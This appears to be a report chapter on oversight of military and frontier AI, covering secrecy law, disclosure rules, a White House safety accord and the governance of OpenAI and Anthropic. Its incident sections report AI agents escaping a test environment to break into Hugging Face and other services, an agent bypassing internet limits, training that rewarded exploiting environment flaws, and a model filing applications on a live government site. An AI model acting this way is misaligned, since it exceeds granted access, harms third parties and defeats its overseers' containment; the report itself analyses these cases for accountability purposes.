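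For especially sensitive work, the DoD can set up a special access programme, which admits only people on an approved list. By law, the department must notify the defence committees of Congress and wait 30 days before starting one. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary may notify only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design nuclear weapons or make their fuel is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. This applies even if a private citizen worked it out in a library. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. No law automatically makes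 AI research secret from its creation, but a language model that worked out part of a nuclear weapon design could create restricted information on a company's own servers.

If a defence agency says that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can still issue a secrecy order like the wartime ones whose effects Gross measured. An AI company can largely avoid these orders by not applying for patents.

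Most AI companies rely on trade secrecy instead. Information counts as a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because rivals don't know it. US law protects an employee who confidentially reveals a trade secret to an official or lawyer to report a suspected crime. An employee who knows of wrongdoing in a classified programme can go to an inspector general or to Congress, but risks prison by going to the press.

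| Kind of secrecy | Who may see the information | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | People with the right clearance and a need to know | The agency that classified it, or the president |
| Special access programme | People on the programme's list, plus a few members of Congress | The same, usually on the advice of the programme's managers |
| Atomic Energy Act | People with clearance for nuclear information | The Department of Energy, in some cases jointly with the DoD |
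| Invention secrecy order | The inventor, government reviewers and anyone they permit | The patent office, once the defence agency no longer objects |
| Trade secrecy | Anyone the company chooses | The company; a court or regulator can demand it, usually in confidence |

A defence contract can be subject to both military secrecy and business confidentiality, as were the AI contracts that The Intercept obtained. The DoD could have withheld the blacked-out passages even if the company had agreed to publish them, and in most cases the company could have withheld them even if the DoD had agreed.

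### Who checks military AI

Congress has the most power over defence AI because it approves the money. Members of the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees can see classified material without a clearance, though their staff need one. The Constitution also protects members who reveal secrets during their work in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record. Few have done the same, partly because a member who did could lose a committee seat. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027 and can call hearings and issue subpoenas that Republican chairs might not have wanted.

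The DoD's inspector general can audit classified programmes and publish a summary. In 2022 the inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on augmented-reality headsets that soldiers might not want to use. The headsets never worked well enough, and the Army has since moved the contract from Microsoft to Anduril. But the secretary of defence can stop an audit on national security grounds, provided he tells Congress. President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate them.

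The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and doesn't answer to the president. It can examine secret work and often publishes an unclassified version of its findings, but it can only recommend changes. In 2022, it recommended that the Department of Defense improve how it listed its AI projects.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own equipment. The office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. The office now has fewer people to test a growing amount of AI, which is harder to test than a gun because a new version of a model can behave differently from the last one.

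President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. The rules that accompanied it banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. They also required agencies to list their riskiest systems each year and take extra care with them, though senior officials could grant exceptions. A later president can withdraw such rules, and Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025.

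The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University that favours stronger limits on government power, examined this oversight in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). It found that the DoD often hides even basic facts from Congress and the public, including which systems it is adopting and whether they work. The DoD's lists of AI projects are secret, although a 2023 count reportedly included more than 800 unclassified ones. The DoD has also cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the danger to civilians. Toh and Ayoub considered Biden's rules inadequate and feared in March 2026 that Trump would weaken them.

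They also question, as Toh and Mullins do, whether suppliers let the DoD itself see enough. If suppliers withhold too much as trade secrets, classification also shuts out anyone else who might have noticed a problem.

The DoD's case for secrecy is strongest for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If an army knew which paint made a targeting system mistake tanks for lorries, it would use that paint on its tanks. Toh and Ayoub describe how American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that fairly simple jamming could defeat. Commanders would not want such a fault published while soldiers were still flying the drones. Secrecy can also protect the spies and sensors that supplied a system's data.

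These are reasons to keep details from the public. They don't explain why committees with access to classified information should lack basic facts, or why the DoD needs fewer testers, who already have that access. The DoD could also publish how many systems it has tested and how many failed without naming them or describing the failures.

### What private developers have to disclose

Until recently, American AI companies could choose whether to tell the public about their models' dangers. Most leading developers publish a system card with a major new model, describing the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. The developer chooses the tests and writes up the results, so readers have to take much of the card on trust. The card describes the commercial model, but a version adapted for classified work may behave quite differently, for instance by refusing fewer requests.

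California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also report the risks of using their own models internally, but only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is very little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, although a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

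Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), explains that these developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and less if somebody is in imminent danger of death or injury. The office can pass the report to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, though CalMatters (2025) notes that legislators may receive a version with the companies' trade secrets removed. Members of the public can't get the report through a records request, so for now they have about as little access to it as to a classified report. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents reported to it.

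New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois lawmakers have considered outside audits of developers' safety plans, which SB 53 doesn't require.

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which closely follows the governor's account, reports that the recommendations would require independent testing during training as well as after release. They would also allow the state to order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and to limit the use of AI to design its successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

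The European Union's AI Act has wider reach because it covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a version of a model made only for a defence ministry. A model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies is still covered. If a developer moved its most dangerous work into a military-only product, the act would no longer cover the work that outsiders have most reason to examine.

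At federal level, the companies have made promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including to stop them from hacking into other systems;
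- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The auditors report to the company's own board. This is better than having no outside review, but the public would learn of a bad audit only if the board, or somebody else who had read it, chose to disclose it.

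The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December. They hope the board committees will meet by 31 January 2027.

### Government influence without funding

The US government has also learned about new models, and affected who gets them, without paying for their development. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and officials say early access lets them look for dangers such as cyberattacks before a model is released more widely.

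Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying a full launch at the government's request. It first limited the model to a small group of partners and gave the authorities their details, but didn't name them publicly. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that thorough safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

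OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had just seen the government give Anthropic an order. On 12 June the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let it supply Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Neither case involved a defence contract, so avoiding defence money doesn't protect a company from government intervention.

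Early access to AI models gives officials knowledge that they don't have to share. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that legislators had attacked the White House's approach as "ad-hoc". A government that tests a model in private may make it safer, but this is not external oversight if the government is also a customer. Officials who wanted the model for military use would have a reason not to disclose faults they considered tolerable.

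The same problem affects the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the DoD's risk memo on Anthropic. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

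At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, though the force's leaders had warned companies that week against delaying incident reports. The leaders put Michael in charge of designing the system through which developers will report breaches and other failures. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary advice on preparing for such incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

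Michael's role could discourage companies from reporting candidly. Anthropic would have to report its failures through a system designed by an official who still calls it a security risk, and other suppliers have seen how he used its disagreement with the DoD. A reporting system works better when companies don't expect to lose contracts over what they report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends trying legal protections for developers that report early and honestly.

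Reporting security breaches to the government may also become compulsory for developers. According to Hindustan Times, the charter asks whether the law should require it, and MeriTalk reports that Clayton has said the force is considering the idea. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not given the force any authority. Nobody has yet said whether the public would see the reports.

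### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. During the test, AI agents running on those models left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, including many of OpenAI's rivals. The case is useful for studying disclosure because the main dates are public.

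The early dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as given in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Other dates come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the DoD was running the same test as a classified programme.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Would classification have allowed it? |
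|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed test models reaching the open internet | Yes, inside the programme |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff on duty let the test continue | Yes, inside the programme |
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them | Yes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement | Yes, unless officials persuaded it to keep quiet |
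| About 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible | Only with official approval |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Only with official approval |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published reports | Only after officials had reviewed them |

Hugging Face was able to publish first because nobody had a right to stop it from describing an attack on its own servers. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity. OpenAI might have published without Hugging Face's announcement, but there is no way to know. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI told Hugging Face ten days after the break-in.

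OpenAI's first account left out what data the agents had reached and how long they had been inside. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and by 24 July OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). In an update four days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

In its August report, OpenAI admitted that the alerts in May and June could have led it to act sooner, and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. The second admission may be the most useful part of the disclosure, because other developers can check their own training for the same mistake. Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks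 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The two outside groups were METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. OpenAI decided what they could see, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it. The public has only OpenAI's account on that question, unless prosecutors learn more. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents.

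The disclosure laws contributed little. A Californian official said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, because the law covers only a short list of harms, such as deaths and injuries, that happen outside a test. In Europe, a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the incident was caused mainly by a research model it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with one another. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training or testing.

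### The same incident in a classified programme

A classified test might not have gone wrong in the same way, because the DoD keeps its secret networks separate from the internet and agents would have had much more trouble getting out. But this separation doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI had also described its test environment as highly isolated.

If agents had escaped anyway, Hugging Face would still have noticed and could have published its findings, but it might never have learned whose agents they were. An official would have had to decide that telling the company would do less harm than saying nothing, and telling it could have revealed both a secret programme and a serious failure.

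Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and then spread to computers around the world, is a partial precedent. Private security researchers discovered it in 2010 and published what it did. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Because Stuxnet was a weapon rather than a failed test, its makers had an even stronger reason to stay silent.

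METR and Redwood could have investigated a classified programme only with clearances and an invitation, and officials would have reviewed their text before publication. State prosecutors would have had almost no chance of investigating it, because states generally can't enforce subpoenas against federal agencies, and the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit. Other AI companies probably wouldn't have heard about the fault in training unless they had staff with clearances.

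The classified version could have been better in one respect, because an inspector general can demand internal documents and could have asked who saw the warnings and why they let the test continue, which METR and Redwood agreed not to ask. A congressional committee could have called the managers to a closed hearing and cut their budget. But these investigators would first have had to know about the incident, and managers who had ignored two alerts would have helped decide whether to tell them. If the work had been in one of the most restricted special access programmes, only a few members of Congress would have known it existed.

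### Late reports to governments

OpenAI handled another incident much less well. In June 2026 one of its agents gained access to data at Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health insurance scheme, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian. In its July statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

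Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. That doesn't excuse the delay, because until OpenAI spoke, the agency had little chance to judge the damage for itself or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Anthropic was also slow to disclose an incident. Between May and August, a model it was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after failing to load a practice version of the form. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and disclosed it publicly in October. The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

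These cases may differ from the Hugging Face one mainly in how the victim learned of the breach. Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced it within days, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The Australian government apparently heard about its breach from OpenAI, so the company controlled the timing. Private developers are freer than a classified programme to disclose an incident, but they can also delay disclosure, and they are hard to punish for waiting until governments set deadlines that cover such cases.

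Australia plans to change this. Albanese has promised a new AI safety regulator, and his government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including that it consider making companies report AI incidents within a fixed time and allow independent assessments of their models. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such laws could bind OpenAI, which wants to do business in Australia, but they would have much less effect on an agent run by the DoD, because governments are generally immune from one another's courts.

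## Company charters and securities filings: what investors can control

A government has to pass a law to make a private developer report a failure, but investors can bargain for information and influence before they invest. They get these through private contracts and the company's charter, the legal document that sets out the kinds of shares and who elects the directors. The leading AI developers have mostly written their charters to limit what investors can control.

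### What an investor gets for the money

A share is a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else. An ordinary share usually also has one vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can't order anyone to release a model or hold one back.

Venture investors often bargain for the first claim on the money if the company is sold, as well as for information and a board seat. They may also get vetoes over a few decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank above theirs. These vetoes protect the investment and don't usually cover which models the company trains.

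Investors can also refuse to invest again, and no charter can prevent that. The threat matters a great deal to a developer that expects to need more money next year.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which exist to make a profit and serve a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

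Overall, the duty gives directors more freedom, because they can give up profit for safety with less fear of a lawsuit. Only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model can't sue under this law. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and it doesn't need an outside auditor.

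### OpenAI from capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

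Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It got a capped share of the profits, a licence to use OpenAI's technology and the right to supply OpenAI's computing, but no seat on the board. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this minutes before the public did. Within days Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

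The charter gave investors no power to reverse Altman's dismissal, but they didn't need that power. Microsoft had the computers and the licence that his team would need to carry on elsewhere, and if the team had left, the board would have kept a company with hardly any staff.

This is strong evidence that investors can have power without votes, but it does little to show that they prefer speed to safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. The new board had reason to welcome that finding, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

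OpenAI then tried to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of its plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the recapitalisation of 28 October 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds will have changed these percentages.

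The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop a release, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security. At the time, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so a Foundation decision to overrule the company would have been made largely by the people running it.

Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and covers models built after AGI. An independent panel must confirm any claim that AGI has been reached. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI offer its models to American national security customers through any cloud provider, which means a private investor's contract had previously limited how OpenAI could sell to the DoD.

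### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds its power through a special Class T share, which pays it nothing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would need directors willing to do it.

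The trust has not always used its full power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists the board seats as of 7 October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, and holders of preferred shares had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust controlled the other four seats, enough for a majority, but had left one empty since May. Its appointees therefore had only three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie in most cases.

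It is also hard to tell how secure the trust is. As loops notes, the trust agreement was not public then, and the charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look better qualified for general corporate governance than for AI safety.

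The founders hold the other large part of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the directors the trust doesn't choose. If Anthropic issues more shares, the Class F share gains enough votes to keep that percentage.

No founder controls that share alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides. If they can't agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shareholders, so the public's votes could then settle the matter.

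The founders also own Class A shares, so outsiders have less than the remaining 49.9%. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, or roughly 9% of the company at its valuation when it listed. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the sale price. The founders therefore have a great deal to gain from fast growth, whatever other investors want.

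The founders' special share expires if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row and another 450 days then pass. According to Reuters' account in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its power of appointment.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta spend their advertising revenue on AI, and both have also borrowed heavily for data centres since 2025. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, because their shares have ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta for the same reason.

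Anthropic went public with a similar arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of its five classes of shares was for sale. Zuckerberg's extra votes belong to shares with a claim on Meta's profits, and he gives up votes when he sells them, but Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their shares and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

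| Company | Who can choose most of the board | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Share in profits, with little direct say over directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Cast under half the votes for the remaining seats |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Cast just under half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Cast about two-fifths of the votes |

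Founders who hold a majority of votes can still yield to pressure from investors. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds, and the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Altimeter couldn't outvote him, but he cut about 21,000 jobs over the next few months, partly because advertising had slowed. He continued to fund virtual reality.

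A company's promises to others are also less secure when a founder controls it. When Google bought DeepMind, the laboratory's founders reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its work for military purposes. They then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's classified agreement with the DoD shows that such a promise gives little protection once the buyer owns every share.

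### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). The public could not read the draft until 26 October.

Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share in its pricing notice of 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The first reports valued the sale at $81.3 billion, but the banks then took up an option on another 147 million shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the total was 1.127 billion shares when the sale closed on 20 November, or about $93.5 billion. The founders sold almost $2 billion of that, and the company received the rest, before fees.

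Business partners bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, name Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia as buyers, with Nvidia due to buy $10 billion. They call Anthropic the first frontier laboratory to list, although SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already listed. According to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), the private shares are Class N, which normally have no vote.

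These partners have influence through their contracts instead. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, those three shareholders will get more than half of roughly $450 billion in cloud commitments. A partner that supplies the computers could disrupt Anthropic's research much more easily than a shareholder with a few per cent of the votes.

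### What a listed company has to disclose

A company selling shares to the public must disclose its accounts, main risks, large shareholders and important lawsuits in a prospectus. The SEC reviews the prospectus before the sale but doesn't vouch for it, as the front page of Anthropic's states. Investors can sue if the prospectus was misleading. After the sale, the company must report every quarter and announce certain major events within four business days.

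The usual test for disclosure is whether a fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test can lead companies to disclose information that safety laws don't require. Anthropic's prospectus shows that by 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It therefore did not urgently need money to pay its existing bills, though its future computing contracts were several times larger.

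The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 94 pages long, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic warns that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that insurance might not cover a catastrophe. It also says its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, and warns that opponents of data centres have become better organised. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

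Lawyers write the risk sections of securities filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers doesn't show how likely the company thinks they are. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and presents itself as much like a normal company as it can.

A danger to the public isn't necessarily material to investors. Securities law doesn't require a developer to publish its safety test results, and it lets companies redact parts of important contracts. A small defence contract may not appear in filings at all. The DoD's award to Anthropic is so small relative to the company's sales that Anthropic might not have to disclose it if its dispute with the DoD hadn't made the award important.

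A listed company must report a material breach of its own computer systems, normally within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds. The rule is meant to warn investors about attacks on the company. It probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident even if OpenAI had been listed, because OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

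Secret military work is largely exempt from disclosure to investors. SEC rules forbid companies to put classified information in their filings, so shareholders may not know that their company has a classified project. The law also lets the head of a national security agency, acting with the president's authority, excuse a company from some record-keeping duties. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave that authority to the director of national intelligence.

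### Do investors push for speed over safety?

Critics of private finance gained some good evidence in February 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

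That exception depends on rivals, not on shareholders. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which has no investors, teams also cut back on safety because of rivals. Investors may still have contributed to the change, because a company that fell behind would find it harder to raise money.

Pressure from the DoD is a less likely explanation. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but it was a complete rewrite that must have taken much longer to prepare. Two days later Anthropic refused the DoD's terms, so it was not giving way to every powerful customer.

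The prospectus gives the critics more support. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. The cloud contracts also discourage a long pause, which could cut sales without reducing what Anthropic owes. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the contracts' $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Other estimates of its computing commitments run as high as $800 billion.

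Yet both companies held back work later in the year, and their investors didn't stop them. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

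| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company held back | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August, Anthropic | Riskier training exercises for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
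| September, OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had got past limits on internet access |
| September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do |

These decisions count against the claim that private investors always make developers press on. They are weaker evidence that investors will accept caution for its own sake, because each decision followed a failure that could cost the company money. The Hugging Face attack led to a subpoena and a Senate investigation, and investors might well prefer a pause to another scandal. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best of the four examples, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. A costly pause over a danger mainly to outsiders would be stronger evidence.

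Officials and rivals may have affected these decisions too. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Slowing down is also less risky for a leading developer when several others do it at about the same time. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He holds a majority of Meta's votes, and the company has a profitable advertising business, so caution in 2026 was not limited to companies with a trust or a nonprofit in charge.

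Altman also gave safety as his reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. This suggests that he expected public shareholders to make safety work more difficult, or at least to distract from it. OpenAI was still negotiating a private funding round of about $30 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027.

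Amodei took the opposite view of going public. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the shares rose by more than 34% that day. Investors evidently bought despite the promise, but they may not have believed it would cost them anything. A pause that made Anthropic miss its sales forecasts would be a better test, but the company has not been public long enough to have faced one.

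For now, competition explains the February change better than investors' orders do, and the companies' own failures explain most of the pauses. Outsiders can't rule out private pressure, because investors make their demands in board meetings and phone calls that companies rarely have to disclose.

### Money from the Gulf states

Sovereign wealth funds invest a government's money, often by buying the same shares as private investors. The Gulf monarchies' funds are large enough to finance frontier AI on a scale few private investors can match. These investments are commercial in form, but foreign governments ultimately decide where the money goes.

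Anthropic was wary of investment from Gulf states at first. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, though a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund became the largest buyer. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

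Amodei estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the funds no control over the company. He also recognised that a fund with no votes could gain influence through the promise of more money later. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, in September 2025.

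The memo is better evidence of commercial pressure than most public statements, because Amodei wrote it for his own staff. It shows Anthropic giving up a principle because it feared falling behind richer rivals, but not that a Gulf investor asked the company to release a model sooner or change how it tested one.

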